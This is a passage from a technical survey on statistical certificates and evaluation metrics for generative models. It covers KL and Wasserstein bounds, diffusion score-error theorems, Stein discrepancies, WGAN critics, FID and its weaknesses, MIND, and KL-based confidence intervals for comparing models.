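The Gaussian example assumed that we know how ℓ varies. In general we need a proven bound s on its standard deviation. Cantelli's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(x_i)+s\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta n}}$$

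Very negative values of ℓ are always rare. The mean of p/q under Q is at most 1, so ℓ falls below −t with probability at most e^(−t). There is no such bound for very large values, which come from outputs that are almost impossible under P. A model that produces such an output one time in a million can have a huge KL with no sign of it in the samples.

The average must also be over Q, not P. In the example from Arsenyan and colleagues in the first section, with 1 percent of the mass near 10,000, KL(Q‖P) is about 100 but KL(P‖Q) is only 0.01, even though the means are far apart.

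On a bounded space, we can avoid the assumption about tails by using total variation directly. It equals the mean under Q of max(0, 1 − p/q), which always lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$W_1(Q,P)\;\le\;D\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\Big)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right)$$

For a perfect model, every term in the sum is zero. On the ten-dimensional cube with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a perfect model therefore passes with 1,500 samples, whereas the certificate based on samples alone needs at least 1.5 billion when the target is uniform. Defects can also be easier to detect. The model that lost half of a 60-million-point grid has q = 2p at every output, so a single evaluation is enough to detect a defect that otherwise takes at least 7,400 samples.

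These certificates can still fail to certify good models, because a small W1 doesn't imply a small KL or total variation. Suppose a Gaussian target has standard deviation 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, and the model's mean is off by 0.01 in the narrow direction. W1 is 0.01, but KL is 50, so the transport inequality gives a bound of 10 on W1. Targets close to a low-dimensional surface have many such narrow directions. If the target lies exactly on the surface, KL is infinite for any model with a density on the full space.

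The normalising constant causes a different problem. For a Boltzmann target with energy U,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_Q\big[\log q(x)+U(x)/kT\big]+\log Z$$

We can estimate the first term from samples, but we also need an upper bound on Z. Suppose a molecule has two stable shapes, each with probability one half, and a flow reproduces one of them perfectly and never produces the other. Then log q + U/kT has the same value at every output, just as it would for a perfect model of a target with normalizing constant Z/2. No number of samples from the flow will reveal the missing shape unless we know Z, which lets us calculate that ℓ is log 2 instead of zero.

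We can get the bound from samples of P, because the mean of q·exp(U/kT) under P is at most 1/Z. But good samples from such a target are often scarce, as we saw in the first section. Photographs are harder because p has no formula. The average of log q over real photographs determines KL(P‖Q) only up to the unknown entropy of P, and we need KL(Q‖P) instead.

### Bounds from the score of a diffusion model

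A diffusion model starts from a process that gradually turns a target output x into noise. In the standard version, the state at time t is e^(−t)x + √(1−e^(−2t))·ξ, where ξ is a standard Gaussian vector. Let s_t be the score of this state's distribution. Anyone who knew s_t exactly could run the process backwards and turn noise into samples from P.

A real model departs from this ideal in three ways. It uses a network ŝ_t in place of s_t, it starts from pure noise instead of the fully noised target, and it moves in N discrete steps. Stéphanovitch proves that, for large enough N,

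$$W_2(Q,P)\;\le\;C\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{N}\log^3N+\int\big(\mathbb E\,\|\hat s_t-s_t\|^2\big)^{1/2}dt\right)$$

where the average is over the noised target at time t. The first term covers the steps and the starting point, because the theorem sets the running time to log N. It also covers stopping slightly early, which avoids the very steep scores at the lowest noise levels. Flow matching, which learns a deterministic velocity field instead of a score, has a similar bound with log²N.

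The theorem requires the target density to have the form exp(−u + a), where u is strongly convex and a changes by at most K‖x−y‖^β between any two points x and y, with β between 0 and 1. This allows rough densities and mixtures of two standard Gaussians centred at m and −m, for which K = ‖m‖. It rules out heavy tails and targets on a low-dimensional surface.

C doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, but it grows exponentially with parameters such as K, so well-separated clusters make C very large. The learned score must also satisfy the same smoothness bounds as the true one, up to a constant factor, because later steps can amplify an early error by an amount that depends on how steep the learned score is. For a certificate, we would have to prove that the network satisfies these bounds.

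Arsenyan and colleagues give explicit constants. Suppose that −log p curves at least as fast as it does for a standard Gaussian, and that the average of ‖x‖² is at most d. Let h be the largest time step, T₁ a parameter that sets the running time, and e√d a bound on the score error. For a score without random noise, their theorem becomes

$$W_2(Q,P)\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\big(2e^{-T_1}+17.1\,h+19.6\,e\big)$$

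To certify W2 ≤ 0.1 in ten dimensions, we can give each term a third of the total. The model then needs about 65,000 steps and a score error of at most 0.0017. For comparison, a standard Gaussian's score has a typical length of about 3. The error must stay within this limit at every point in space, and no finite set of checks can establish that without a proven bound on how fast the error varies. Random errors with mean zero average out over the steps, so their weight in the theorem is about 80 times smaller at this step size.

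Neither bound involves samples from the model. The problem moves from estimating a distance to bounding the error of a network.

### What the training loss shows

Diffusion models learn from a denoising loss. For each target output, training adds noise and asks the network to predict a vector v, which is the added noise rescaled and with its sign reversed. The true score s_t is the average of v over all the outputs and noise that could have produced the same noised point. Therefore

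$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat s_t-v\|^2=\mathbb E\,\|\hat s_t-s_t\|^2+\mathbb E\,\|v-s_t\|^2$$

*Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* (2025) includes a proof of this standard result. The left side is the loss, which we can measure on fresh target data. The first term on the right is the score error we need. The last term is the same for every model, so it cancels when we compare two models on the same data. But we can't compute a single model's score error from its loss without knowing this term.

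We know the score in a few cases. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the formula for a Gaussian target with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. After we add noise of variance σ² to each coordinate, the score at x is −(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹x.

For a standard Gaussian in ten dimensions with σ = 1, the last term is exactly 5. A root-mean-square score error of 0.0017 adds only 0.000003 to it. The loss on a single draw has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so reducing the standard error to 0.000003 would take around 6 × 10¹¹ draws. Averaging ‖ŝ_t − s_t‖² directly avoids this noise but requires a formula for s_t. A formula for p is usually not enough, because the noised density is an integral over the whole space.

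In *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimate the last term from a dataset. At a given noise level, the optimal loss depends on how uncertain the original image remains given its noised version. To compute this uncertainty, they weight each image in the dataset by how likely it is to have produced the noised one, using random subsets when the dataset is large. Training schedules based on the gap between actual and optimal loss improved FID by 2 to 14 percent on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

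However, this is the optimal loss for the dataset, not for the distribution behind it. A model that reaches this loss has learned the score of the noised training images, so exact sampling from it would return those images. The model's distance from P would then be the distance between the training set and P. Xu and colleagues point out that reaching the optimum may mean overfitting, and present the gap between a model's loss and the optimum as a measure of fit to a dataset.

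### Stein discrepancies

Some methods need the score of P itself but neither Z nor any samples from P. Gorham and Mackey (2015) introduced one in *Measuring Sample Quality with Stein's Method*. For a function g that assigns a vector to each point, let

$$(\mathcal T_Pg)(x)=g(x)\cdot\nabla\log p(x)+\nabla\cdot g(x)$$

Multiplying 𝒯_P g by p gives the divergence of p·g, which integrates to zero when p vanishes far away. The mean of 𝒯_P g under P is therefore zero for every well-behaved g. The Stein discrepancy S of a distribution is the largest mean of 𝒯_P g under that distribution, over all g whose values and derivatives are at most 1 and whose derivatives are 1-Lipschitz. Computing 𝒯_P g doesn't require Z, because Z doesn't affect the gradient of log p.

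In *Measuring Sample Quality with Diffusions* (2016), Gorham, Duncan and colleagues relate S to W1. They consider a particle that drifts towards higher values of p while being moved by random noise. If particles with different starting points come together quickly, then W1(Qₙ,P) is at most an explicit constant times the larger of S and S^(1/3). For smoother targets, the bound is linear in S apart from a logarithmic factor. S is also at most a constant times W2, so a large S rules out closeness in W2.

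This theorem makes no assumption about where the points came from, so it bounds the distance from the sample itself to P. That makes it useful for judging a fixed set of points, but S can't be small unless the sample is close to P. For the ten-dimensional standard Gaussian, the theorem therefore can't give a bound below 0.1 with fewer than about 1.5 × 10¹³ samples, even for a perfect model.

S is also difficult to compute, and according to *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026), no efficient way to do so is known in higher dimensions. Gorham and Mackey replace S with a version that imposes the smoothness conditions only between selected pairs of sample points, which can be computed by solving d separate linear programs. The two versions agree up to a factor that depends on the dimension.

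*Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels* (2017) studies kernel Stein discrepancies, which have a closed form. The function g comes from a space built from a kernel, and the squared discrepancy of Q is an average over pairs of outputs. We can estimate this average from n samples with an error of order 1/√n in any dimension. But using it to bound W1 takes at least about (1/ε)^d samples, for the same reason as with the kernel distances in the last section.

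The guarantee also depends on the kernel. *The Polynomial Stein Discrepancy for Assessing Moment Convergence* (2024) restates the known result that with Gaussian or Matérn kernels in three or more dimensions, the discrepancy can tend to zero even when the samples don't approach P. The inverse multiquadric kernel, which falls off more slowly with distance, avoids this for a wide class of targets. The guarantee for this kernel is in a distance defined using only bounded Lipschitz functions, which is weaker than W1 when outputs are unbounded.

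Scores also carry little information about the relative weights of separate clusters. On a line, let P be an equal mixture of Gaussians with standard deviation 1 centred at −5 and 5, and let Q be the Gaussian at 5 alone. Half of the mass is in the wrong place, and W1 is 5. But the scores of P and Q are almost the same near 5, so S is below 0.000005. The theorem still holds because its constants are enormous, as particles take very long to cross between the clusters. This parallels the example of the missing molecular shape, where the density ratio was constant on all the samples. Diffusion models compare scores at every noise level. With enough noise the clusters overlap, and the score then depends on their weights.

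### PAC-Bayes bounds for Wasserstein GANs

The one-sided certificate from the section on convergence needs target data that was not used in training. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Generative Models* (Mbacke, Clerc and Germain, 2023) removes this requirement. Its bounds apply to Wasserstein GANs, which are generative adversarial networks whose discriminator, called a critic, estimates W1.

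Instead of a single generator, they consider a probability distribution ρ over generators, which training may choose after seeing the data. They compare it with a prior distribution π, fixed beforehand. Let F be a class of 1-Lipschitz critics that contains −f whenever it contains f, and let d_F be the largest difference in mean that any critic in F shows. For a fixed λ > 0 and n target data points, with probability at least 1 − δ,

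$$\mathbb E_{\rho}\,d_F(P,Q)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\rho}\,\mathbb E\,d_F(P_n,Q_n)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda D^2}{4n}$$

The inner average on the right is over fresh model samples. The term KL(ρ‖π) accounts for using the same data to choose the generators and to evaluate them. If ρ = π, this term is zero, and the best λ gives a margin of D√(ln(1/δ)/n), the same as the earlier certificate gives with n model samples and n data points.

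The margin shrinks like 1/√n in every dimension when λ is of order √n and KL(ρ‖π) stays bounded. But if F contains all 1-Lipschitz functions, the first term on the right is the average plug-in distance, and the number of samples needed to make its bias small grows exponentially with the dimension. If F contains only small networks, the first term can fall much faster, but the bound then covers only the differences those networks can detect, not W1.

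Mbacke and colleagues tested the bound on two mixtures in the plane, one of 8 Gaussians on a ring and one of 25 on a grid. They truncated the ring data to a disc of radius 3.2 and the grid data to a square of side 8.2. The generators and critics had three hidden layers, with 100 units per layer for the ring and 200 for the grid, and limits on the weights made the critics 1-Lipschitz. They used part of the training data to set the centre of the prior and the rest to compute the bound.

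The certificates were of the same order of magnitude as the critic's loss on test data, and were described as non-vacuous by Mbacke and colleagues. Mbacke and colleagues set λ = n/32, so the last term of the bound is at least D²/128 for any amount of data. This is 0.32 for the ring and 1.05 for the grid, or 5 and 9 percent of their diameters. The certificates also concern the trained critic's class, not W1. In two dimensions we could have estimated W1 itself, since the plug-in distance converges quickly there.

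### Guarantees about training

Another kind of theorem says that a training method would produce a good model. In *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023) assume that a smooth map turns a uniform random point with d coordinates into an output from P. Here d is the intrinsic dimension and the map has β + 1 derivatives. Under further conditions, which stop the image of the map from folding or pinching, they construct classes of generators and critics for which the trained model's average W1 error is at most of order

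$$n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+d)}\quad\text{or}\quad n^{-1/2},$$

whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of training points. No method can achieve a better rate over all such targets.

The theorem doesn't certify any particular trained model, because it concerns the generator that exactly solves the minimax problem between the two networks. Real training alternates gradient steps and may stop far from that solution. Two runs on the same data can produce a good model and a collapsed one, and we can't tell which is which from the theorem alone. The theorem also averages over possible training sets, gives no numerical values for its constants, and assumes that the target is smooth, which we can't confirm from the data.

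A certificate applies to a specific model, and it remains valid even if training went badly or we don't know how the model was trained.

The difference is larger for models that respond to a prompt or another input. *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss* (Park, Moon and Kim, 2026) assumes that the correct output distribution moves by at most a constant times the change in the input. With n training examples, d_x input coordinates and d_y ≥ 3 output coordinates, the best possible W1 error, averaged over inputs, is then of order n^(−1/(d_x+d_y)). For five input and ten output coordinates, an error of 0.1 takes about 10¹⁵ training examples, ignoring constants, compared with 10¹⁰ for the outputs alone.

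That average can be small even when the errors on rare inputs are large. An input with probability 1/n is missing from n training examples about 37 percent of the time, and if no similar inputs appear either, the data contain no information about its correct outputs. The same is true of n test examples, so a certificate for the average over inputs doesn't certify each input separately.

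## What experiments and current evaluations show

We can check an estimate of W1 only when we know the true distance, and we don't know it for most pairs of high-dimensional distributions. In *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) therefore constructed pairs with known W1 distances, in up to 12,288 dimensions.

### Distances with a known answer

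Their construction makes the upper and lower bounds on W1 coincide, as they did for the ten parcels in the first section:

1. Scatter some points aᵢ in space, give each a height bᵢ, and let u(x) be the smallest of the values ‖x − aᵢ‖ + bᵢ. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and its graph looks like a set of overlapping funnels.
2. Draw a point from a starting distribution and slide it straight towards the bottom of its funnel. The moved points form the second distribution.
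3. Sliding lowers u by exactly the distance travelled. The average distance travelled is therefore the cost of a transport plan and also the difference in mean of a 1-Lipschitz function, so it must equal W1.

The table shows results for a starting distribution that is uniform on a cube of side 5, with four funnels. The plug-in estimate uses 4,096 samples from each distribution.

| Dimension | True W1 | Plug-in estimate |
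|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 2.42 |
| 16 | 1.94 | 4.13 |
| 32 | 1.82 | 7.26 |
| 64 | 1.41 | 12.01 |

In 64 dimensions the estimate is more than eight times the true distance. Two independent samples of this size from the starting distribution are also about 12 apart, by the same nearest-neighbour calculation as in the grey-image example, so a perfect model would score no better than this one.

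The benchmark also has image pairs. Their starting distributions come from generators trained on CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 coordinates) and on CelebA faces (12,288 coordinates), with a little noise added. The next table compares the plug-in estimate, again from 4,096 samples, with estimates from three kinds of Wasserstein GAN critic.

| Pair | True W1 | Plug-in | Gradient penalty | Spectral normalisation | Batch c-transform |
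|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 funnel | 29.7 | 31.2 | 66.3 | 20.4 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 funnels | 18.8 | 25.3 | 36.2 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| CelebA, 1 funnel | 58.2 | 66.0 | 212 | 179 | 15.2 |
| CelebA, 16 funnels | 29.8 | 53.5 | 64.4 | 78.8 | 2.6 |

The plug-in estimate does much better here than on the 64-dimensional cube. Korotin and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the images lie close to a low-dimensional surface, which fits the theory of intrinsic dimension. But for both datasets the estimate is worse on the closer pair, and for CelebA it is 80 percent too high on that pair. Certifying that a model is close to its target requires accurate estimates at distances far smaller than any in the table.

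### Critics as estimates of W1

*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) presented the critic's loss as an estimate of W1, up to a constant factor that depends on how training limits the critic's slope. It also reported that the loss tracked the visual quality of samples during training, so it was useful for monitoring. The constant is unknown, which doesn't matter for monitoring but prevents the loss from certifying that W1 is below a given value.

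Later work tried to control the slope more precisely. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, compared four methods against accurately computed distances between subsets of standard datasets:

- **Weight clipping** forces every weight of the critic into a small interval, such as −0.01 to 0.01.
- **A gradient penalty** adds a cost whenever the slope of the critic differs from 1 at randomly chosen points between the two samples.
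- **The c-transform** puts no limit on the critic f. For each point y of the second sample, it replaces −f(y) by the smallest value of ‖x − y‖ − f(x) over the points x of the first. The constraint in the dual problem then holds automatically between the sample points.
- **An entropic version** of the c-transform replaces the minimum with a smooth average.

The c-transform gave more accurate estimates than the methods that constrain the slope, but it did not produce the best images when used to train a generator. The estimates are also of the distance between two samples, so even a perfect one has the plug-in bias.

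The image table shows that the slope constraint can fail badly. The means of an L-Lipschitz function under two distributions differ by at most L times W1. On the first CelebA pair, the gradient-penalty critic's means differed by 3.6 times the true distance, so, apart from sampling error, its slope must reach at least 3.6 somewhere. Spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer to limit how much it stretches its input, still allowed a slope of at least 3.1. Without a proven bound on the slope, these critics provide neither an upper nor a lower bound on W1.

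One method in the benchmark enforces the constraint exactly, by keeping the rows or columns of every weight matrix orthonormal. On the 64-dimensional pair with four funnels, where the plug-in estimate was 12.01, this method's critic gave 1.43 against a true distance of 1.41. With 256 funnels, it gave 0.80 against a true distance of 1.28. Both values are lower bounds, apart from sampling error, but one cannot tell from an estimate of 0.80 alone whether the critic has found the best function.

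### Accurate transport and good images

Korotin, Genevay and colleagues (2021), in *Do Neural Optimal Transport Solvers Work?*, built a similar benchmark for W2. They used the fact that the gradient of a convex function is always an optimal map for squared distance. Each pair started from a mixture of three Gaussians, and the solvers had to recover the map in 2 to 256 dimensions. The score was the mean squared error of the learned map as a percentage of the target's variance.

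In 256 dimensions, the best solvers had errors of 2.6 to 2.8 percent, compared with 67 percent for the best linear map and 88 percent for a solver trained on exact transport plans between small batches. Most of the leading solvers had an advantage because they use the same type of convex network that the benchmark used to generate the true maps.

Even an error of 2.7 percent is large for a certificate. Applying the learned map and the true map to the same starting points gives a coupling, so W2 between the learned output and the target is at most √0.027, or 16 percent, of the target's root-mean-square spread. We can compute this bound only because we know the true map. For an ordinary model, we would have to prove that the learned map carries Q onto P, which is the original problem.

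More accurate transport did not lead to better images either. On faces, the solver trained on small batches moved samples in a direction almost unrelated to the true one, yet generators trained with it produced good images. A solver built on convex networks recovered the maps well but produced the worst images of the methods tested. Good-looking samples from a model trained on a "Wasserstein loss" are therefore not evidence that its W2 distance to the target is small.

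Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) explain part of this in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. Using real data, they compared a generator that outputs actual images from the dataset with a distribution concentrated on k cluster centres. The cluster centres had a clearly smaller distance to the data when measured between batches.

The reason is the same as for the collapsed grey-image model, which is the case k = 1. For any k images, the smallest W1 we can reach by choosing their weights is the mean distance from a data image to the nearest of the k. Geometric k-medians clustering chooses the k images that minimise this distance. Its centres are blurry compromises between many images, and no batch of k sharp, real images can achieve a smaller W1. Stanczuk and colleagues confirmed that models trained to minimise the distance between batches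 produce blurry images. Entropic smoothing, which reduces the number of samples needed, did not prevent the blur.

They trace the remaining trouble to the pixel distance. Shifting a 32 by 32 image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every coordinate by 1, so the shifted image is 55 away from the original. A uniform grey image is only 28 away. Someone who cares about appearance may therefore not want a certificate in pixel distance.

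### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Most evaluations of image generators compare features instead of pixels. A network trained to classify photographs, usually Inception-v3, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, fits one Gaussian to the features of generated images and another to those of real images. It is the squared W2 distance between the two Gaussians:

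$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_Q-\mu_P\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_Q+\Sigma_P-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\big)$$

where μ and Σ are the means and covariance matrices of the features.

The square root of FID is a lower bound on W2 between the two feature distributions. The mean squared distance under any coupling depends only on the means and the joint covariance, and Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the features can be coupled to have the same joint covariance. The minimum for the Gaussians, which is FID, is therefore no larger than the minimum for the features, which is W2². If the feature network is L-Lipschitz, W2 between the image distributions is at least √FID/L. A large FID can therefore show that the distributions are not close, after allowing for sampling error.

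A small FID can't establish one. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, give an explicit distribution with an FID of exactly zero. Let λᵢ and uᵢ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the target's covariance Σ. Put mass λᵢ/(2 tr Σ) on each of the two points

$$\mu\pm\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}\;u_i$$

This distribution has mean μ and covariance Σ, but it consists of at most 4,096 points. If the target features are independent Gaussians, each with standard deviation σ, a typical target point is about 61σ from the nearest of these points, so W1 is at least about 61σ. A model that always produced the mean feature vector would have a W1 of only 45σ.

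Berthet and colleagues turned this into an attack on real images. They started with 4,096 copies of one image and altered each copy slightly so that its features moved towards one of the points above. This cut FID to 11 percent of its original value, although the copies still looked identical.

Computing features also discards information, because many different images can share the same 2,048 numbers. A small distance between features puts no limit on differences that the features don't capture, so no score computed from features alone can bound W1 between the image distributions, however many samples it uses.

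### Why 50,000 samples

FID requires estimating a 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries. With 2,048 samples or fewer, the estimate doesn't have full rank. Berthet and colleagues describe 50,000 samples as the usual requirement.

A rough calculation shows the size of the bias. Suppose again that the features are independent with variance σ², that the model is perfect, and that we know the target's mean and covariance exactly. With n samples, the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance scatter around σ² with a relative variance of d/n. FID adds up the squared errors in their square roots, each of which is about σ²d/(4n) on average, so the total is

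$$\frac{d^2}{4n}\,\sigma^2$$

when n is much larger than d. For d = 2,048, this is 21σ² with 50,000 samples and more than 200σ² with 5,000. The total variance of the features is 2,048σ², so the bias falls from roughly a tenth of it to about 1 percent. Real features have strongly correlated coordinates, which makes the bias smaller, but it still falls like 1/n. That is far better than the n^(−1/d) of the plug-in Wasserstein distance, because FID has only to estimate two moments.

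In 2020 Min Jin Chong and David Forsyth showed that the bias in FID differs between models, so FID can rank the worse model higher. Their correction computes FID at several sample sizes n and extrapolates to 1/n = 0. This removes most of the bias, but the result is still a distance between fitted Gaussians.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Mikołaj Bińkowski and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids the bias. It is a squared maximum mean discrepancy between features, with the kernel (x·y/d + 1)³. The estimator leaves out the comparison of each sample with itself, so it averages zero for a perfect model at any sample size. However, this kernel compares only the first three moments. The two distributions on a line in the earlier example have the same mean, variance and third moment, so their discrepancy under this kernel is zero, even though turning one into the other requires moving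 all of the mass.

### The Monge Inception Distance

Berthet and colleagues propose keeping the Inception features but replacing the fitted Gaussians with a sliced distance. Their score, the Monge Inception Distance (MIND), averages the squared W2 between projections onto 100 to 1,000 random directions. They multiply the average by 3d, or about 6,000, to bring the values into FID's range.

For two distributions that differ only by a shift, this makes MIND three times FID.

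Berthet and colleagues claim that MIND with 5,000 samples can replace FID with 50,000. Their tests used a diffusion model trained on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet photographs, with a pool of 100,000 real images and 50,000 generated ones for each model. One test compared the score between two sets of real images with the score between real and generated images. MIND needed about 5,000 samples to separate the two cases, while FID needed more than 10,000.

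Another experiment tested whether each score correctly ranked five checkpoints from a single training run. A third tested whether each score ranked sets of images by how strongly they had been altered. The images were blurred, faint squares were drawn over them, or 1 to 10 percent of the dataset was replaced with faces from CelebA. Each test had 512 trials per sample size. At 5,000 samples and above, MIND ranked the altered sets more reliably than FID.

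But a kernel discrepancy on the same features ordered both the checkpoints and the altered images about as well as MIND did, so the evidence favours MIND over FID more clearly than over other alternatives. MIND is also faster than FID, taking less than a hundredth of the time at 5,000 samples. It was more robust than the kernel discrepancy to the moment-matching attack, which reduced MIND to 31 percent of its original value and the kernel discrepancy to 12 percent.

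These tests measure how reliably a score ranks distributions whose order the experimenters already know. Ranking checkpoints also assumes that later checkpoints are closer to the data. The experiments support using 5,000 samples to follow a training run or detect the kinds of changes tested, but they don't give an error probability for a new pair of models of nearly equal quality.

Unlike FID, MIND is zero only when the two feature distributions are identical. But it isn't a practical way to bound W1, even between the feature distributions, because under the general inequality for sliced distances, halving the bound on W1 in 2,048 dimensions requires a sliced distance 2^2,048 times smaller.

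### Confidence intervals for comparing two models

Reported FIDs of 4.16 and 4.67 don't show whether the difference could be due to the choice of test images. *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (Gao, Sun and Su, 2026) constructs a confidence interval for the difference in two models' closeness to the target, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of a Wasserstein distance.

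The plug-in W2 is unsuitable for this because it is biased. A confidence interval for the difference between two models would also require the joint distribution of two estimates that share the same test data, and that distribution is not known.

With KL, the difficult part cancels. If the models have densities q₁ and q₂,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_2)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_1)=\mathbb E_P\big[\log q_1(y)-\log q_2(y)\big]$$

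The unknown term 𝔼_P log p appears in both divergences and cancels. The remaining term is the mean of a function we can evaluate, so we can estimate it by averaging over test data and compute an ordinary confidence interval, with an error of order 1/√n in any dimension. The f-divergences are a large family of distances based on density ratios, and Gao and colleagues prove that KL is the only smooth one for which this works, up to a constant factor.

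The method requires each model's density at the test points. Normalizing flows provide it, as do diffusion models with a deterministic, invertible sampler. A language model gives a text's probability as the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

The paper compares two versions of one diffusion model, with 50 and 100 denoising steps. The average log density is 17.02 higher with 100 steps, with an interval from 16.63 to 17.40. FID is also better with 100 steps, but that comparison has no interval. For an image with 3,072 coordinates, the gain in log density is only about 0.006 per coordinate, yet it is well outside the sampling error.

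The interval certifies which model has the smaller KL divergence, and by how much. It doesn't measure how close either model is to the target, because divergences of 1,000 and 1,017 give the same difference as 1 and 18. The KL ranking can also disagree with the W1 ranking. For example, let P be a standard Gaussian on a line, let Q₁ be P with 1 percent of its mass moved to near 10,000, and let Q₂ be P shifted by 0.2. KL(P‖Q₁) is 0.01 and KL(P‖Q₂) is 0.02, so with about 5,000 test points the interval will usually show that Q₁ has the smaller KL. But the W1 distance from P is about 100 for Q₁ and 0.2 for Q₂.

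### Coarse tests for categorical outputs

Text, genetic sequences and database records consist of symbols instead of continuous values. We can still define W1 for them, for example by using the number of differing positions as the distance. But thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10¹⁴¹ sequences, so a test that counts repeated outputs is impractical unless the target concentrates on very few of them.

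One remedy is to merge the outputs into k groups and test whether the model gives each group the right frequency. An identity test on 100 groups needs on the order of 1,000 samples to detect an L1 distance of 0.1 between the model's group frequencies and the target's. Merging can hide differences but not create them, so any difference in the group frequencies proves that the model differs from its target.

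Grouping outputs before testing saves samples only when the model's errors line up with the groups, as when a model produces too many common outputs and we group outputs by their probability under the target. Suppose instead that there are a million possible outputs, the target is uniform, and the model's errors have random signs and add up to an L1 distance of 0.1. If we merge the outputs at random into 100 groups, most errors cancel within each group, and the distance shrinks by a factor of about 100. Ignoring constants, detecting the remaining distance takes around 10 million samples, compared with 100,000 for a test on the original outputs.

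Passing the test certifies that the model and the target have similar group frequencies. This gives a useful bound on W1 only if the members of each group are close together. Grouping texts by topic and length gives no useful bound, because two 30-token texts on the same topic can differ in all 30 positions.

### Memorised training data

A model that only returns random images from its training set can score better on FID than a perfect model if FID is computed against that same training set.

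The bias formula shows why a model that memorises its training set can get half the score of a perfect model, where lower is better. Suppose there are 50,000 training images, 50,000 outputs and independent features with variance σ². The memorising model's outputs differ from the training set only through resampling, which adds 21σ² on average. A perfect model draws fresh images from P, so its outputs and the training set each contribute sampling error, for a total of 42σ².

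KID has a milder form of the same fault. Its average is zero for a perfect model but slightly negative for the memorising model, because some of that model's outputs are exact copies of each other or of the reference images.

Using held-out images as the reference ranks the two models correctly. With 50,000 of them, the perfect model still scores 42σ² and the memorising model scores 63σ², but the difference is only 1 percent of the total variance of the features. A model that produces new images with slightly wrong colours or contrast could easily score above 63σ² and rank below the one that copies. The means and covariances of 50,000 images are close to those of P even though the images are a poor approximation of P. In the example of uniform noise images, a model that has memorised 50,000 of them is at a W1 distance of about 22 from the target, farther than the collapsed grey model.

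Exact copying is easy to detect. Among 1,000 outputs from a model with 50,000 memorised images, we expect about ten repeated pairs. Adding faint noise to every output removes the exact repeats, so a more robust check is to pool the training set with an equal number of held-out images and find each output's nearest neighbour in the pool. If the model doesn't copy, that neighbour should be a held-out image about half the time.

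Gao and colleagues leave memorisation outside the scope of their method, but the density of held-out images is very sensitive to it. Suppose a model returns training images with independent noise of standard deviation 0.01 on each of 3,072 coordinates, and a test image is 5 away from the nearest training image. The distance lowers the log density by 125,000, while the narrow peaks raise it by only about 11,000. A uniform model on the unit cube would have a log density of zero everywhere, so it would score far higher.
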